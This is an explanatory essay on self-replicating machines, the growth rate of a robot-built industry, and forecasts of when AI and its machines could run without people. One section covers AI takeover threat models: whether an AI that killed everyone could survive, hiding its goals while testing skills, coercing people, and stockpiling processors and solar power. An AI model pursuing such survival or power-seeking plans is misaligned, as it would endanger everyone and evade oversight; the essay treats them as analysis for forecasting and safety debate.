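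In 2005, researchers at Cornell University showed a stack of four motorised cubes that built another stack in about two and a half minutes. People put the new cubes at fixed loading points, and each cube contained its own motor and electronics. The stack was closer to von Neumann's machine in its sea of parts, but also fairly close to the robot with the fuse. The engineer Gregory Chirikjian's design for a lunar factory, described in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, likewise has robots that can assemble copies of themselves from a complete set of parts, which other sections of the factory would have to supply.

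RepRap, an open-source project that began in 2005, focused on making parts rather than assembling them. Its 3D printer can print many of the plastic parts for another printer, or "a substantial fraction" of its own parts, according to IEEE's *Self-replicating Machines*. When the project announced its first successful copy in 2008, the physicist Michael Nielsen shared the news in *Machine replicates itself* (2008), then added a correction explaining that the printer had made only the parts unique to RepRap and that somebody had to add standard bought components by hand.

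Those components included the motors and electronics. *Self Replicating Machines on the Moon* treats these as the key parts of any self-copying machine and the structure as relatively trivial. RepRap prints mainly structure, so it could print a high share of its parts and still be far from full closure. *Are self replicating machines feasible*, a more detailed article on the lunar version, considers motors and electronics that a machine could print for itself.

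### The Autofac

In *It's time for a self-reproducing machine*, the engineer Carl Feynman (2024) proposes a small metal workshop called an Autofac. It would weigh 50 kilograms, fit in a cubic metre, and contain robot arms and miniature machine tools. An AI in a distant data centre would control it. Someone would supply a 60-kilogram package of steel castings, electronics and other parts, which the Autofac would turn into a copy of itself in about a month, leaving a can of scrap and used lubricant.

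He estimates the time from the price of an ordinary machine shop. If he subtracts the cost of the steel and treats the rest as wages, a machinist would need about a year to build another shop, and a professional machinist he asked agreed. He then divides by five because machines one-fifth the size can make their smaller parts in a fifth of the time, and by four because robots don't sleep or rest. He doubles the result because the arms are clumsy:

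1 year × 1/5 × 1/4 × 2 = 0.1 years, or about five weeks

The time needed to make a copy depends heavily on how much slower the arms are than a machinist. If they took ten times as long instead of twice as long, a copy would take half a year.

By weight, the inputs are 92% steel, 6% lubricant and cutting fluid, and 2% everything else. The first Autofacs would import even the steel, some of it already cast into shape, so the 98% that is steel and fluids doesn't count as closure. They would also import about 2,500 kilowatt-hours of electricity per copy, and nearly all their decisions would be made outside the system. Closure would rise only if many Autofacs together built wind turbines and a steel mill, as Feynman proposes. Each would then need just a one-kilogram "starter pack", which seems too small to include the lubricant.

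The engineer who listed the faults of robotic machining cells was replying to this proposal. Other readers concentrated on what the Autofac would have to import:

- **Alloys.** Industry uses a huge number of standard alloys. Feynman thought a few would do, just as four sizes of screw could replace the many on sale. He named a magnet alloy for the motors, cast iron for the frames and a hardenable tool steel, but was unsure what else he would need. A reader pointed out that motor cores usually need thin plates of a special steel with insulation between them, and that making permanent magnets takes a very large electric current.
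- **Tool bits.** Modern shops cut steel with carbide, which the Autofac couldn't make. Feynman would go back to steel cutters. The machine could soften a blunt one with heat, cut a new edge and harden it again. A critic replied that this kind of steel also contains uncommon metals, and that factories switched to carbide because it was worth the cost.
- **Chips.** The Autofac couldn't make its own processors, camera sensors or motor controllers, and Feynman didn't claim that it could. He accepted that the imported parts would be worth far more per kilogram than the steel. One critic thought they would also take much more of the effort than he expected.

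The critic who made that last point still thought an Autofac with imported electronics was technically possible, and had been for decades if people steered it remotely. He objected that it couldn't compete with ordinary factories. Feynman answered that he had simplified the design to shorten the copying time, and that slightly inefficient machines could be worthwhile if they multiplied quickly and their products were worth more than what they consumed.

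That answer is reasonable in principle, but nobody has built the design, so it hasn't passed the test. Some readers also doubted that the AI of 2024 could plan and check such long jobs. Better AI would weaken that objection and might help with design, but the system would still lack a chip plant and the tungsten for its steel.

### How copies can stay precise

One reader asked whether an Autofac could make a drill bit as accurate as its own, to a ten-thousandth of an inch. If every copy were slightly worse than the machine that made it, later copies would soon fail. If errors grew by 10% each generation, they would be more than two and a half times as large after ten generations and more than 100 times as large after 50.

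Feynman replied that toolmakers had solved this problem between about 1750 and 1840, when they learned to make precise tools with less precise ones. One method produces flat metal plates without a flat plate to copy. A worker rubs two plates together with dye between them and scrapes off the high spots until they fit. The plates may still be curved, because a slight dome fits a slight hollow, so the worker makes a third plate and fits all three in pairs. If the first is domed and the second hollow, a third that fits the second must be domed, so it won't fit the first. All three pairs can fit only if every plate is flat.

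Measurement helps in a similar way. A machine that cuts to within a tenth of a millimetre can make a much more accurate part by measuring the part, removing a very thin layer and measuring again. The part's accuracy then depends mainly on the gauge and on how fine the last cut is. This takes time and can go wrong, as when dirt on a part led the machining cells to make a false correction.

Von Neumann's separate description also keeps errors from building up over generations. If each generation made its casting patterns from the previous generation's parts, and every casting shrank by 0.1 millimetres, the parts would be a millimetre too small after ten generations. If each generation works from a digital description instead, the intended size stays the same.

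But the machine still needs a length standard. If it copies its parent's ruler, the ruler's length can also drift from one generation to the next. It could check the ruler against the wavelength of a laser, or against steel gauges supplied from outside. The gauges would be a good import because they are light and last a long time if used only for checking.

Wear also has to stay within limits. Feynman expects an Autofac to make at least seven copies before it wears out, and the screws that position its tools would be less accurate by the seventh. The Autofac could compensate for a while by measuring its own errors, but eventually the screws will need replacing.

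### A small copier or the whole economy?

The alternative to designing a compact self-copying machine is to automate the industry that already exists. With people in it, the world economy can already make all its own parts, including carbide and chips, so it only needs something to replace the people. Feynman thought that putting humanoid robots into existing factories might well be the approach that works.

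Maintenance matters for a small copier mainly because it affects how many copies the machine makes before it fails for good. That number must average more than one, or the population shrinks. At five weeks per copy, an Autofac that worked for 35 weeks without stopping would make seven copies. If it spent 80% of that time waiting for someone to clear metal chips or free a jammed part, it would make only 1.4. At 90%, it would make 0.7, and the line would die out.

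A small self-copying workshop has few kinds of part, and its designers can lay it out for robot arms. If a machine is too difficult to repair, the system can scrap it and melt down the steel. But if its lathe breaks, a single workshop can't turn a new shaft for it. It needs a neighbour that still works, so a group of workshops would be much safer than one.

A system that automated the whole economy could use the spare parts, workshops and suppliers that already exist for almost every machine. But it would have to maintain a vast range of machines, most of them designed for human hands. Its robots would need to be general enough to repair a paper mill, a crane and a chip plant, and they would have to repair one another.

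One of Feynman's readers described an Autofac as a very simplified economy and suggested designing one by removing things like piano factories from the real economy. A machine industry could keep large steelworks and chip plants but use fewer alloys, standard motors and older chips. It would be less efficient than today's industry, but if it needed no workers, wasting some steel and electricity would probably be acceptable. This approach seems more promising than fitting everything into one cubic metre, because chemical plants, furnaces and chip plants work badly or not at all below a certain size.

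A self-copying factory, such as an Autofac, that imports its chips also depends on maintenance at the plant that makes them. It might replace its own bearings and sharpen its own cutters, but it can't keep copying itself without people as long as technicians have to clean the chip plant's process chambers.

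## How fast could a self-building industry grow, and what would slow it?

An industry that needed no workers could probably double in size every year or two, according to the main published estimates, though it would take several years to reach that speed. The estimates assume that machines can do every essential job, including repairs. If they can't, growth could continue for a while as people moved into the remaining jobs. How long that growth lasted would depend on how many of those jobs there were, where they were, and whether production could continue with them unfilled.

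### Why labour limits growth

As long as factories need workers, there is little point in building many more than people can staff. Binder notes that people consume about four-fifths of what the US economy produces, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment.

If robots did the work, nearly all output could go into more machines and robots. The speed of growth would then depend on how quickly a set of machines could make another set.

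Suppose a factory needs one installed machine for every machine it makes in a year, and its power supply needs another quarter of a machine. Making one machine a year then ties up 1.25 machines, so the stock can grow at a rate of 1 ÷ 1.25, or 0.8 a year. If a tenth of the machines wear out each year, the rate falls to 0.7:

growth rate = new machines per machine per year − share that wears out per year

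If new machines start work immediately, the doubling time is about 0.69 divided by the growth rate, which is one year in this case.

### Binder's calculation

Binder does a similar calculation for the whole US economy. He starts with the government's input-output tables for 2017, which list what each of 402 industries buys from the others. Aluminium smelters, for example, buy electricity, ore and machining. The economist Wassily Leontief developed this kind of table in the 1930s. In 1945 he used his tables to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and he was right to within a couple of percentage points.

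Binder then adds each industry's equipment and buildings and the rate at which they wear out. Next, he replaces all the workers with robots and computers. His more technical series of posts from 2026, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, assumes that a $30,000 robot working around the clock replaces about four full-time workers. It uses 398 industries instead of 402, which makes little difference.

The last step is to find the mix of industries that can grow fastest, using a method John von Neumann worked out. If all output goes back into production, the fastest growth an economy can sustain comes from a mix in which every industry grows at the same rate. With too few power stations, for instance, factories would stand idle. In Binder's fastest-growing mix, construction rises from 4.7% of output to 19.5% and machinery from 1.1% to 17.1%, while making robots takes only 1.4%.

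The doubling time gets longer as he adds more costs and delays:

| What the calculation includes | Plants run as they do now | Plants run around the clock, with stops for maintenance |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 1.1 years | 0.8 years |
| Also the cost of robots and computing | 1.2 years | 0.9 years |
| Also dearer mining and energy | 1.4 years | 1.0 year |
| Also delays in building and installation | 1.5 years | 1.2 years |
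| Also a share of output for consumers | 3.0 years | 2.2 years |

Delays slow growth because a half-built factory uses up steel and machinery without producing anything. If machines make new machines at a rate of a per year, and each new machine takes d years to start work, then, ignoring wear, the growth rate g satisfies g = a × e^(−g × d). If a is 0.7, a half-year delay lengthens the doubling time from one year to 1.3 years, and a two-year delay lengthens it to two years. With the two-year delay, making the machines twice as productive would shorten the doubling time only to 1.4 years. The calculation in the table assumes average delays of one month for equipment and six months for buildings.

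The last row depends on what people want. One of Binder's readers asked who would buy the output of an economy that kept doubling so fast. The fastest-growing mix of output is mostly machinery, metals and buildings, so somebody would have to want more industry for its own sake or for later use. Binder expects countries and companies to reinvest most of their output to keep up with rivals. That is plausible, especially in an arms race, but we can't determine from input-output tables whether it would happen.

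Raw materials have a fairly small effect on the calculated growth rate, because mining is only about 1% of output. Oil is the main exception, since the cheap reserves would run out after the economy had grown severalfold. Running everything on nuclear power, or on solar power with four hours of battery storage, would lengthen the doubling time with round-the-clock operation from 0.9 years to about 1.4 or 1.5, not counting construction delays. Another reader objected that four hours of storage is far too little for a reliable supply. Binder agreed, so the solar estimate is probably too optimistic.

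### A slow start from today's economy

Today's economy makes many consumer goods and services but not enough machinery for such rapid growth. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* calculates how long the shift to making more machinery would take if people kept consuming as much as they do now. It uses the output of utilities, mainly electricity, as a rough measure of the whole economy, because every industry needs energy and power stations take a lot of equipment to build.

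Utilities take 4.3 years to double their output if plants run as they do now, and another 1.9 years to double it again. Running plants around the clock cuts those times to 2.4 and 1.4 years, but half-year construction delays and a 50% savings rate would lengthen them to 4.3 and 2.3 years. Machinery and metals output doubles within months because it starts as a small share of total output. The number of robots passes 20 million in about four years.

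People would still be useful during this period, and factories might employ more of them than before. Binder expects investors to compete for machinery and construction workers, which would raise the prices of physical goods at first. Scrapping homes, shops and offices for their materials would speed up growth by a few months at most, since people are using most of these buildings and a house contains little that a factory needs.

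### Davidson and Hadshar's two methods

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar reached a similar doubling time with much simpler arithmetic in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI.

Davidson and Hadshar's preferred method compares the value factories add with the value of their physical capital. In 2022, US manufacturers added $2.6 trillion of value using $5.4 trillion of physical capital. At that rate, the capital would take about two years to produce its own value. Davidson and Hadshar think AI management could make factories two to four times as productive, so they shorten the estimate to a year or less.

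The two-year figure ignores compounding and wear, which partly cancel. Compounding would shorten the doubling time to about 1.4 years if new capital started work at once, and subtracting 10% a year for wear would lengthen it again to about 1.8 years. A more serious problem is that the method doesn't count the mines, power stations and roads that manufacturers rely on, although Binder's tables include them.

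The other method is to estimate how soon a robot could pay for itself. A manual worker in the United States earns about $40,000 a year. Davidson and Hadshar assume a robot would do six times as much, partly by working day and night, so a $100,000 robot would earn back its cost in five months. The robots would also have to build new factories quickly, which raises the estimate to between one and two years. Cheap AI labour for design and management could then bring it down to about a year.

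They put less weight on the second method and describe the whole article as a rough research note. They conclude overall that robot numbers would at first double in "a few years, rather than months or decades". They credit Binder and a colleague with suggesting the factory method, so the agreement between the two estimates is weaker evidence than if they had been made independently.

Unlike Binder, Davidson and Hadshar expect a large increase in output while people still do the physical work. AI could direct workers through cameras and earpieces, organise firms better, and replace office workers, some of whom would move into manual jobs. They estimate that these changes could raise physical output about tenfold before robots took over. After that, they expect growth to speed up as robots become cheaper to make, whereas Binder's main calculation holds technology fixed.

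### How fast robot production grows now

Robot production currently doubles about every three years on average, according to Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for the research group Epoch AI. The average covers very different machines:

| Type | Made in 2025 | Doubling time of yearly production |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | About 16,000 | 6 months |
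| Four-legged robots | About 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robot arms | About 570,000 | About 8 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | About 33 million | About 3.5 years |
| Drones | About 16 million | About 2.7 years |

Robot arms do most of the industrial work and have the slowest growth. Humanoid production is growing faster than Binder's whole economy, but from a very low base, and most buyers want the robots for research or marketing. Denain and Rivière therefore doubt that the six-month doubling time is a reliable trend.

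A shortage of precision gears would also limit humanoid production. A reducer is a set of gears that lets a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. The humanoid in the report needs six reducers of one type and four of another, and the world makes about three million and two million of these a year, respectively. Even if they all went into humanoids, they would be enough for only 500,000 robots a year. At the present growth rate, humanoid production would reach that limit after about five doublings, or two and a half years.

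Suppliers can build more factories for gear reducers. Denain and Rivière think that after a sudden jump in demand for robots, reducer output could plausibly rise 10- to 30-fold by 2030, enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year. New robot factories take at least six to nine months to build in China and usually two years or more elsewhere.

These figures describe factories run by people, so they don't contradict Binder's. Denain and Rivière mostly set aside the possibility of robots building robots. Their historical examples show that output of one product can grow very fast when a country gives it priority. In the Second World War, the yearly growth of American fighter production rose from 1.25-fold to 2.8-fold. But the country did this partly by converting car factories, and a whole economy can't double its output by switching factories from one product to another.

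The gear shortage reveals a weakness in Binder's method. Because he treats each industry as a whole and measures its purchases in dollars, an industry may look big enough even when one essential component is scarce. A reader made a similar point about advanced chips. Binder replied in *The AI Industrial Explosion* that he doubted chips would be the limit, since they are a small part of the capital the economy needs. But he said he hadn't investigated in detail, and that the problem might not be visible because chips are counted within a larger sector.

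### What repairs do to the growth rate

Poor maintenance would slow growth by making machines wear out sooner and by keeping more of them out of use. In the example with a one-year doubling time, each machine makes 0.8 new ones a year and 10% of machines wear out each year. If 30% wore out instead, the average machine would last a little over three years rather than ten, the growth rate would fall from 0.7 to 0.5, and the doubling time would rise to about 1.4 years.

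If a quarter of the machines sat idle awaiting repair, the effect would be the same, because output would fall from 0.8 to 0.6 new machines per machine a year. With both problems, the doubling time would be 2.3 years. Growth would stop if wear reached 80% a year, or if seven-eighths of the machines were always idle.

Binder's wear rates are typically 10% to 20% a year for equipment and 2% to 4% for buildings. The US government estimates them from the ages at which owners retire their equipment, so they describe machines that human mechanics have looked after. They may be too low for machines that robots maintain badly. They may also be too high for a model with fixed technology, because they count equipment that owners replaced when something better came along.

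He also tests what happens if machines wear out faster because they work longer hours. The growth rate falls by only 0.025 a year when plants run around the clock with stops for maintenance, and by 0.09 if they never stop. He expects robots to do maintenance faster than human crews. They may eventually do so, but Meta's cabling robots are still slower than technicians.

The cost of repair robots is less of a problem. When repairs were very slow, the robots' own breakdowns multiplied the number of robots the 200-machine plant needed by five. In Binder's calculation, even making all robots and computing ten times as expensive lengthens the round-the-clock doubling time only from 0.9 years to 1.5, before other costs and delays. Slow, expensive repair robots could therefore still sustain rapid growth, as long as they can do every repair and there are enough of them to keep the machines working.

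Rapid growth would also hide some of the maintenance problem. If the number of machines doubles every year and few are scrapped, half of them are less than a year old and only about 3% are more than five years old. Defects in new machines would be common, but most bearings and cables wouldn't have had time to wear out. An industry could therefore grow for several years before anyone learned whether it could maintain old machines.

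A self-building industry might never need to maintain many old machines. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* argues that fast growth favours cheap machines with short lives. If the economy doubled every year for 30 years, it would grow about a billionfold, so a machine that lasted all 30 years would be a negligible part of the total for most of its life. Making equipment 10% to 20% cheaper might shorten its life only slightly. The industry could repair less and scrap more broken equipment, but it would need a steady supply of replacements, including for the parts that are hardest to make.

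### If people still do one task in 20

Binder argues that a few jobs only people can do would not prevent an industrial explosion, because everyone whose job had been automated could move into them. If people had to do one task in 20, output could grow 20-fold before there was a shortage of workers. At one doubling a year, that would take about 4.3 years. It would take longer starting from today's economy. Assuming no construction delays, utilities would reach 20 times their present output in roughly six to nine years if they kept growing at the model's maximum rate after their first three doublings.

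If people have to do a share h of the work, a fixed workforce can support at most 1/h times the original output. Halving the human share allows output to double once more. An industry that had reached the 20-fold limit, with people doing 5% of the work, would have to halve the human share every year to keep doubling every year. After ten years, people could do no more than about one task in 20,000.

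Binder thinks the first 20-fold expansion would leave enough time to automate the last tasks. That is plausible with very capable AI, but the last tasks are likely to be the hardest.

The argument works fairly well for repairs. If the work of America's roughly 540,000 machinery repairers grew 20-fold with output, the country would need nearly 11 million of them, fewer than the number of people now working in American manufacturing. The training is fairly short, so many people who had lost other jobs could learn in time. But if the number of machines doubled every year, the country would have to train about as many new repairers each year as it already had, and it would need enough teachers to do so.

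Timothy B. Lee objects in Asterisk that the remaining jobs would be too scattered for anyone to gather all the necessary people in one area. His examples are mining, logging, climbing telephone poles to replace fibre-optic cables, and crawling through confined spaces to connect them.

Travel and waiting would use up much of the spare labour. If each hour of work took four hours of somebody's time, including travel and waiting, output could grow only fivefold before workers ran short, instead of 20-fold. That is 2.3 doublings instead of 4.3, a loss of about two years of growth. Scattered jobs might therefore make only a modest difference to the first few years of growth, if people were willing to travel. They would matter much more to an industry meant to run without people.

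### When one missing repair stops a chain

The 20-fold figure comes from adding up work as if every hour had the same value, but an hour of repair may be worth far more than an average hour. Suppose a gearbox fails at a mine that supplies a smelter, and none of the robots can replace it. If the smelter has two weeks of ore and a mechanic arrives within one, it loses no production. If nobody comes, the smelter runs out of ore and stops, and then the steel mill and the machine factory stop too, even though their own machines still work.

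The smelter could keep more ore, but that reserve would also run out sooner as the smelter grew. If the smelter doubled its output in a year, the same heap would last one week instead of two. More suppliers would help more. If 20 equal mines supplied the smelter, losing one would cut its ore supply by only a twentieth. The danger is greatest where an industry depends on a few plants. If half the world's production of the scarcer type of humanoid reducer stopped, enough would remain for only 250,000 robots a year, however many motors and batteries other factories made.

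Economists call models of this kind weak-link or O-ring models. The second name comes from the seal that failed in the 1986 Challenger space shuttle disaster, as *The Dynamic Theory of Economic Complexity* (2025) explains. Where people work in the chain also matters. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) argues that the benefit of automating a step depends partly on whether AI can also do the steps next to it, because handing work over takes effort. If people do one step in a chain of 20, machines can do the other 19 without interruption when that step is last, but have to hand the work over and then take it back when it is in the middle.

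Growth models differ on how much weak links, the tasks that improve slowly, limit growth. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) summarises work by Jones and Tonetti in which these tasks hold back the rest. In a model by Davidson and colleagues, growth can accelerate without limit despite bottlenecks if automation spreads fast enough. That condition resembles the need to keep halving the human share of the work.

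### Which assumptions matter most

These forecasts depend on whether machines can do all the essential physical work. Binder assumes that an AI capable of every remote job could also operate any machine with suitable moving parts. The calculation converts each dollar of wages into spending on robots and computing. It treats a mechanic's wages the same as a forklift driver's, although there is much better evidence that machines can replace the driver.

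The economist Pascual Restrepo makes a similar assumption in *We Won't be Missed*. He distinguishes bottleneck work, which is essential for unhindered growth, from supplementary work, which isn't. If computing power keeps expanding, the economy eventually automates all the bottleneck work, while people may keep some of the supplementary work. This supports Binder's view that growth doesn't have to wait for robots that can babysit. But Restrepo assumes that computers can do all economically valuable work. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) changes that assumption and concludes that if even one essential physical task is impossible to automate at any price, the economy still needs people, however much computing power it has.

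Repairs are a strong candidate for such a task today, because robots have done only a few of them, mostly in prepared conditions. This could change, because a task that is expensive but possible to automate becomes worth automating once the shortage of people costs enough, and engineers can redesign machines that are too hard for robots to repair.

Vasco Grilo reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, and commented that Binder had shown an industrial explosion to be possible but had said very little about how likely it is. That seems right about the growth calculation, which can't be used to predict whether robots will learn to replace a gearbox. In their own series, Binder accepts that forecasts of slow growth may be correct if full automation never happens, and calls whether it will happen a question about technology rather than economics.

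Other assumptions change the speed by a factor of about two. The third part of the series estimates that the doubling time could fall to between four and eight months if industry chose the existing or older methods best suited to an economy with cheap robot labour. Some of those methods date from 1947, when factories used more workers and less machinery for the same output. But these methods would give robots more physical work, so they would help only if the robots were already good at it.

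## When could machines manage without people?

Forecasts of when AI and its machines could carry on without people range from within five years to never. Ajeya Cotra thinks it is more likely than not to happen by 2036, while Timothy B. Lee puts the chance at less than 10% within 20 years. Lee accepts that AI may be clever enough within ten years. He and Cotra disagree mainly about how fast robots will improve and spread, and whether companies will have a reason to replace their last workers.

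### Ability and deployment

Cotra's test for self-sufficient AI is whether AI systems could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely if every person suddenly died. Cotra points out that AI could be capable of all the necessary work and still fail the test. If people had been building and maintaining the power stations until then, the AI systems might not be able to make enough robots to take over before the grid failed. Passing therefore depends on which machines are already in place as well as on what AI could do with them.

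She considers this an advantage of the definition, because she expects AI companies, chip makers and their suppliers to race to automate their own work once they can. She doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay them by more than a couple of years, because the industry isn't heavily regulated and likes new technology. If a supplier automated too slowly, an AI company could try to take over the work itself.

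This argument is more convincing for chip design and fabs than for copper mines or makers of industrial valves, which have many other customers and are too numerous for AI companies to replace. Competition also gives companies a reason to employ fewer people, but not necessarily to employ none. A company with one mechanic for every thousand machines has already saved nearly all the wages it can, but it would still fail Cotra's test.

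### Why AI couldn't outlast people today

AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, argues that an AI system that killed everyone today would probably doom itself. It was responding to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who warned that losing a conflict with a powerful AI could be as deadly as everyone on Earth dying in the same second.

AI systems need electricity, and people run the power stations and replace the parts that break. The processors that run AI last about five to seven years. Making new ones requires a global supply chain that has only a few important companies at each step and depends on a lot of unwritten know-how. Without people, the electricity would probably fail first. Servers that Microsoft placed in an undersea tube ran for 25 months with hardly any failures, but their power came from land.

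AI Impacts considers four objections:

- **The AI could work out how to do everything itself.** It would then be staking its future on skills it had never tested. Even robots with excellent hands would have to learn the jobs, as people do.
- **It could test those skills first.** People would find it much easier to notice an AI making chips or running a power grid than to notice that it was lying about its goals.
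- **It could force or persuade people to help.** It would need the cooperation of skilled people all over the world, which is harder to get than the cooperation of a small, chosen group.
- **It might not care about surviving.** An AI without long-term goals might not, but it would also have less reason to seize power in the first place. AI Impacts accepts that an AI might still destroy itself along with everyone else.

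The answer to the second objection is weaker if Cotra is right about deployment. An AI that ran chip factories and power stations would look suspicious today, but it wouldn't if companies had asked it to run them, and its tests would then be part of ordinary business.

One reader complained that the article overlooks obvious ways for an AI to reduce the problem. An AI might, for example, run a small data centre on solar panels and keep three spare processors for every one in use. If each processor lasted six years and the spares didn't deteriorate, the processors would last 24 years in total, though something would still have to install the spares and repair the power supply. The article's argument is therefore strong evidence that AI isn't self-sufficient now, but it doesn't show how much industry an AI would need to survive until it could build more.

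### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

Self-sufficiency is a single threshold, but machines could become less dependent on people by degrees. Cotra (2026), in *Six milestones for AI automation*, a post on her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, describes three stages that any sector of the economy could reach:

- **Adequacy:** without people, the machines can still produce something, however little.
- **Parity:** losing the AI systems would reduce output more than losing the people would.
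- **Supremacy:** removing the people would increase output.

Machines cannot yet run any major sector without people. In farming, for example, removing tractors and other machines would probably cut yields by well over 90%, but removing the people would cut them by 100%. The losses can add up to more than 100% because people and machines depend on each other.

Suppose a factory normally makes 100 parts a day with both workers and AI systems. These invented figures show what it might make without one or the other:

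| Stage | Parts a day without people | Parts a day without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Before adequacy | 0 | 60 |
| Adequacy | 10 | 50 |
| Parity | 45 | 40 |
| Supremacy | 105 | 20 |

A dark factory's stage depends on how long people are away. The imagined machining cell makes all 60 of its parts overnight without anyone, so it is more than adequate until morning. If people stayed away for a year, it would still make only those 60 parts and then stop. To stay adequate, a factory has to keep itself in repair, and its suppliers have to keep sending materials and spares without people too, so the scale makes more sense for a whole sector.

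Supremacy is plausible for a factory because people get in the way of machines. A factory with people in it needs wide aisles, safety cages, and robots that slow down or stop when someone comes near. Once people no longer contributed anything useful, removing them could raise output. Cotra compares this to chess, where a person working with a computer can do no better than accept all its moves.

The most important sector for self-sufficiency is what Cotra calls AI production: chips, fabs, the companies that equip the fabs, power stations, and everything else AI needs to run. Even if this sector were adequate without people, it might not be able to sustain itself. Suppose that, with people, the industry makes new chips equal to half the existing stock each year, and a sixth of the stock wears out each year. Without people, it would need at least a third of its normal output to replace the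 worn-out chips. If it produced only 10% of its normal output, it would be adequate by Cotra's definition, but the number of working chips would fall. The AI systems would survive only if a smaller number of them could still run the industry.

Cotra expects AI research to pass through the three stages first. In April 2026 she thought AI was already close to adequacy in research and would probably reach it within a couple of years. Parity might take another couple of years, and supremacy one more, which would be about 2031. By then AI systems might need orders of magnitude less data to learn skills, including mining, electrical work and chip making. After that, automating AI production would mainly require making enough robots and putting AI to work in enough places.

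### Where Cotra and Lee disagree

In January 2026 Cotra wrote that self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and was more likely than not within ten. She thought that if a plague killed everyone in early 2036, AI could probably keep growing for centuries. Lee told Asterisk that 20 years was the soonest he found plausible. His median estimate was 50 years, and he gave a 10% or 20% chance that it would never happen.

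**How fast robots improve.** Lee expects 10 to 20 years to pass between a working prototype of a robot as capable as a person and 100 million or a billion affordable robots that are easy to repair. He bases this partly on self-driving cars. He said that ten years ago Waymo's software handled 99% of situations correctly, but nobody could predict how long it would take to reach 99.99%. The software works now, but the company still needs years to expand.

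Cotra asked whether he would extrapolate if everyone agreed that the robots were good enough and production was doubling every year. Lee agreed that manufacturing growth becomes fairly predictable once it starts, but not how long the robots last or how easy they are to repair. If production started from the roughly 16,000 humanoids that Denain and Rivière count for 2025, and none of them wore out, the world would have made Lee's numbers of robots by about these years:

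| If production doubles every | 100 million robots | One billion robots |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months, as for humanoids now | 2032 | 2033 |
| Year, as in Cotra's example | 2037 | 2040 |
| 3 years, the average for all robots | 2056 | 2066 |

Changing the assumed growth rate alone can move the date from Cotra's range to Lee's. The historical cases that Denain and Rivière find most comparable suggest that production of the more mature types of robot could double every 10 to 16 months, which is close to Cotra's example. But today's humanoids can't do most of the necessary work, so Lee would say it's too early to start counting.

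Cotra expects one broadly trained AI system to learn mining, construction and repair at around the same time. Lee's examples are machines that each learned one job slowly. If Cotra is right, the slow progress of self-driving cars is weak evidence about future robots, because the cars' software had to learn driving without help from a much more capable general AI. Lee's point about expansion would still apply, since companies would have to build the robots whatever software controls them.

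Cotra thinks there will be strong pressure to automate chip fabs because TSMC isn't expanding fast enough to meet the demand she expects for AI chips. Lee asked whether a fab would run much faster without people, since he assumed that most of the routine work was already automatic and that the remaining staff were there to fix machines, sometimes at night. Cotra answered that automation would make it easier to build more fabs, including in countries without enough skilled workers, and Lee agreed that more fabs would be profitable. Companies therefore have a good reason to automate repairs in fabs, but a weaker one to automate every last repair in the mines that supply them.

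Cotra also thinks very intelligent AI might skip ordinary robots by inventing tiny machines, perhaps partly biological, that might copy themselves within hours using common elements such as carbon and oxygen. Bacteria already do this, so it is physically possible, but nobody knows how to make bacteria-like machines that could build and run a computer.

Lee thinks sufficiently clever AI would probably find some route eventually, though it might take decades. He compared the human body to a bird. Aeroplanes are better than birds in some ways, but engineers are nowhere near building one that is as efficient as a bird and can land on a branch. Cotra's forecast includes both routes, so her probability for ordinary robots alone must be lower than her total.

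### Does faster AI research bring the date forward?

AI has improved at software tasks faster this year than Cotra (2026) expected. In January, she predicted that by the end of the year, the best AI would succeed half the time at tasks that take a skilled person about 24 hours. The best result then was about five hours, and within weeks the next model reached about 12. That estimate was very uncertain, with a range of 5.3 to 66 hours, but in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* she already considered her forecast much too conservative.

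Her later post, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), discusses an investigation of the AI company Anthropic by METR, the AI evaluation organisation where she works. Anthropic's AI capabilities improved about twice as fast between October 2025 and October 2026 as in the year before. The investigators thought AI was probably the main reason the faster pace was continuing, though much of their evidence is redacted.

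Cotra estimates that AI must speed up the company's researchers about tenfold to double the overall pace of progress, because progress also depends on computing power and new ideas keep getting harder to find. If the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation puts superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) within a year.

This could make AI clever enough to run a mine or a chip factory sooner, but it is much weaker evidence about when the robots will be ready. Speeding up research tenfold would not make a factory's concrete set ten times as fast. Better AI might design more durable robots and find ways to build them sooner, but people would have to make the first ones in existing factories.

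AI may also do less well in real work than tests suggest. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares extrapolations from METR's tests with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. The extrapolated length of tasks that AI could complete 80% of the time was 33 times what OpenAI found in its own work and 41 times what Google found. He argues that real work is much messier than the tests. Repair work is likely to be messier still, because a snapped bolt is harder to undo than a bad edit to code.

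### Other forecasts and what they measure

Most published forecasts are about something easier than self-sufficiency. Many cover only office work, and others are about whether machines could do a job, not whether companies would have put them in place.

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning roughly that a company would rather rely on AI alone for its research than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. It also gives a 35% to 65% chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028. The forecast for AI researchers assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) describes such a slowdown, as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040, when it would otherwise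 have arrived in 2030.

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) also covers only office work and similar jobs. In its most extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, which is still slower than Lifland and colleagues forecast.

In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) reports that Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has a median estimate of 2040 for "full automation", a term Patel doesn't define in the introduction. Erdil gives about a 20% chance of an AI takeoff before 2029 that produces systems more competent than any human expert, while Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project puts the chance above 50%.

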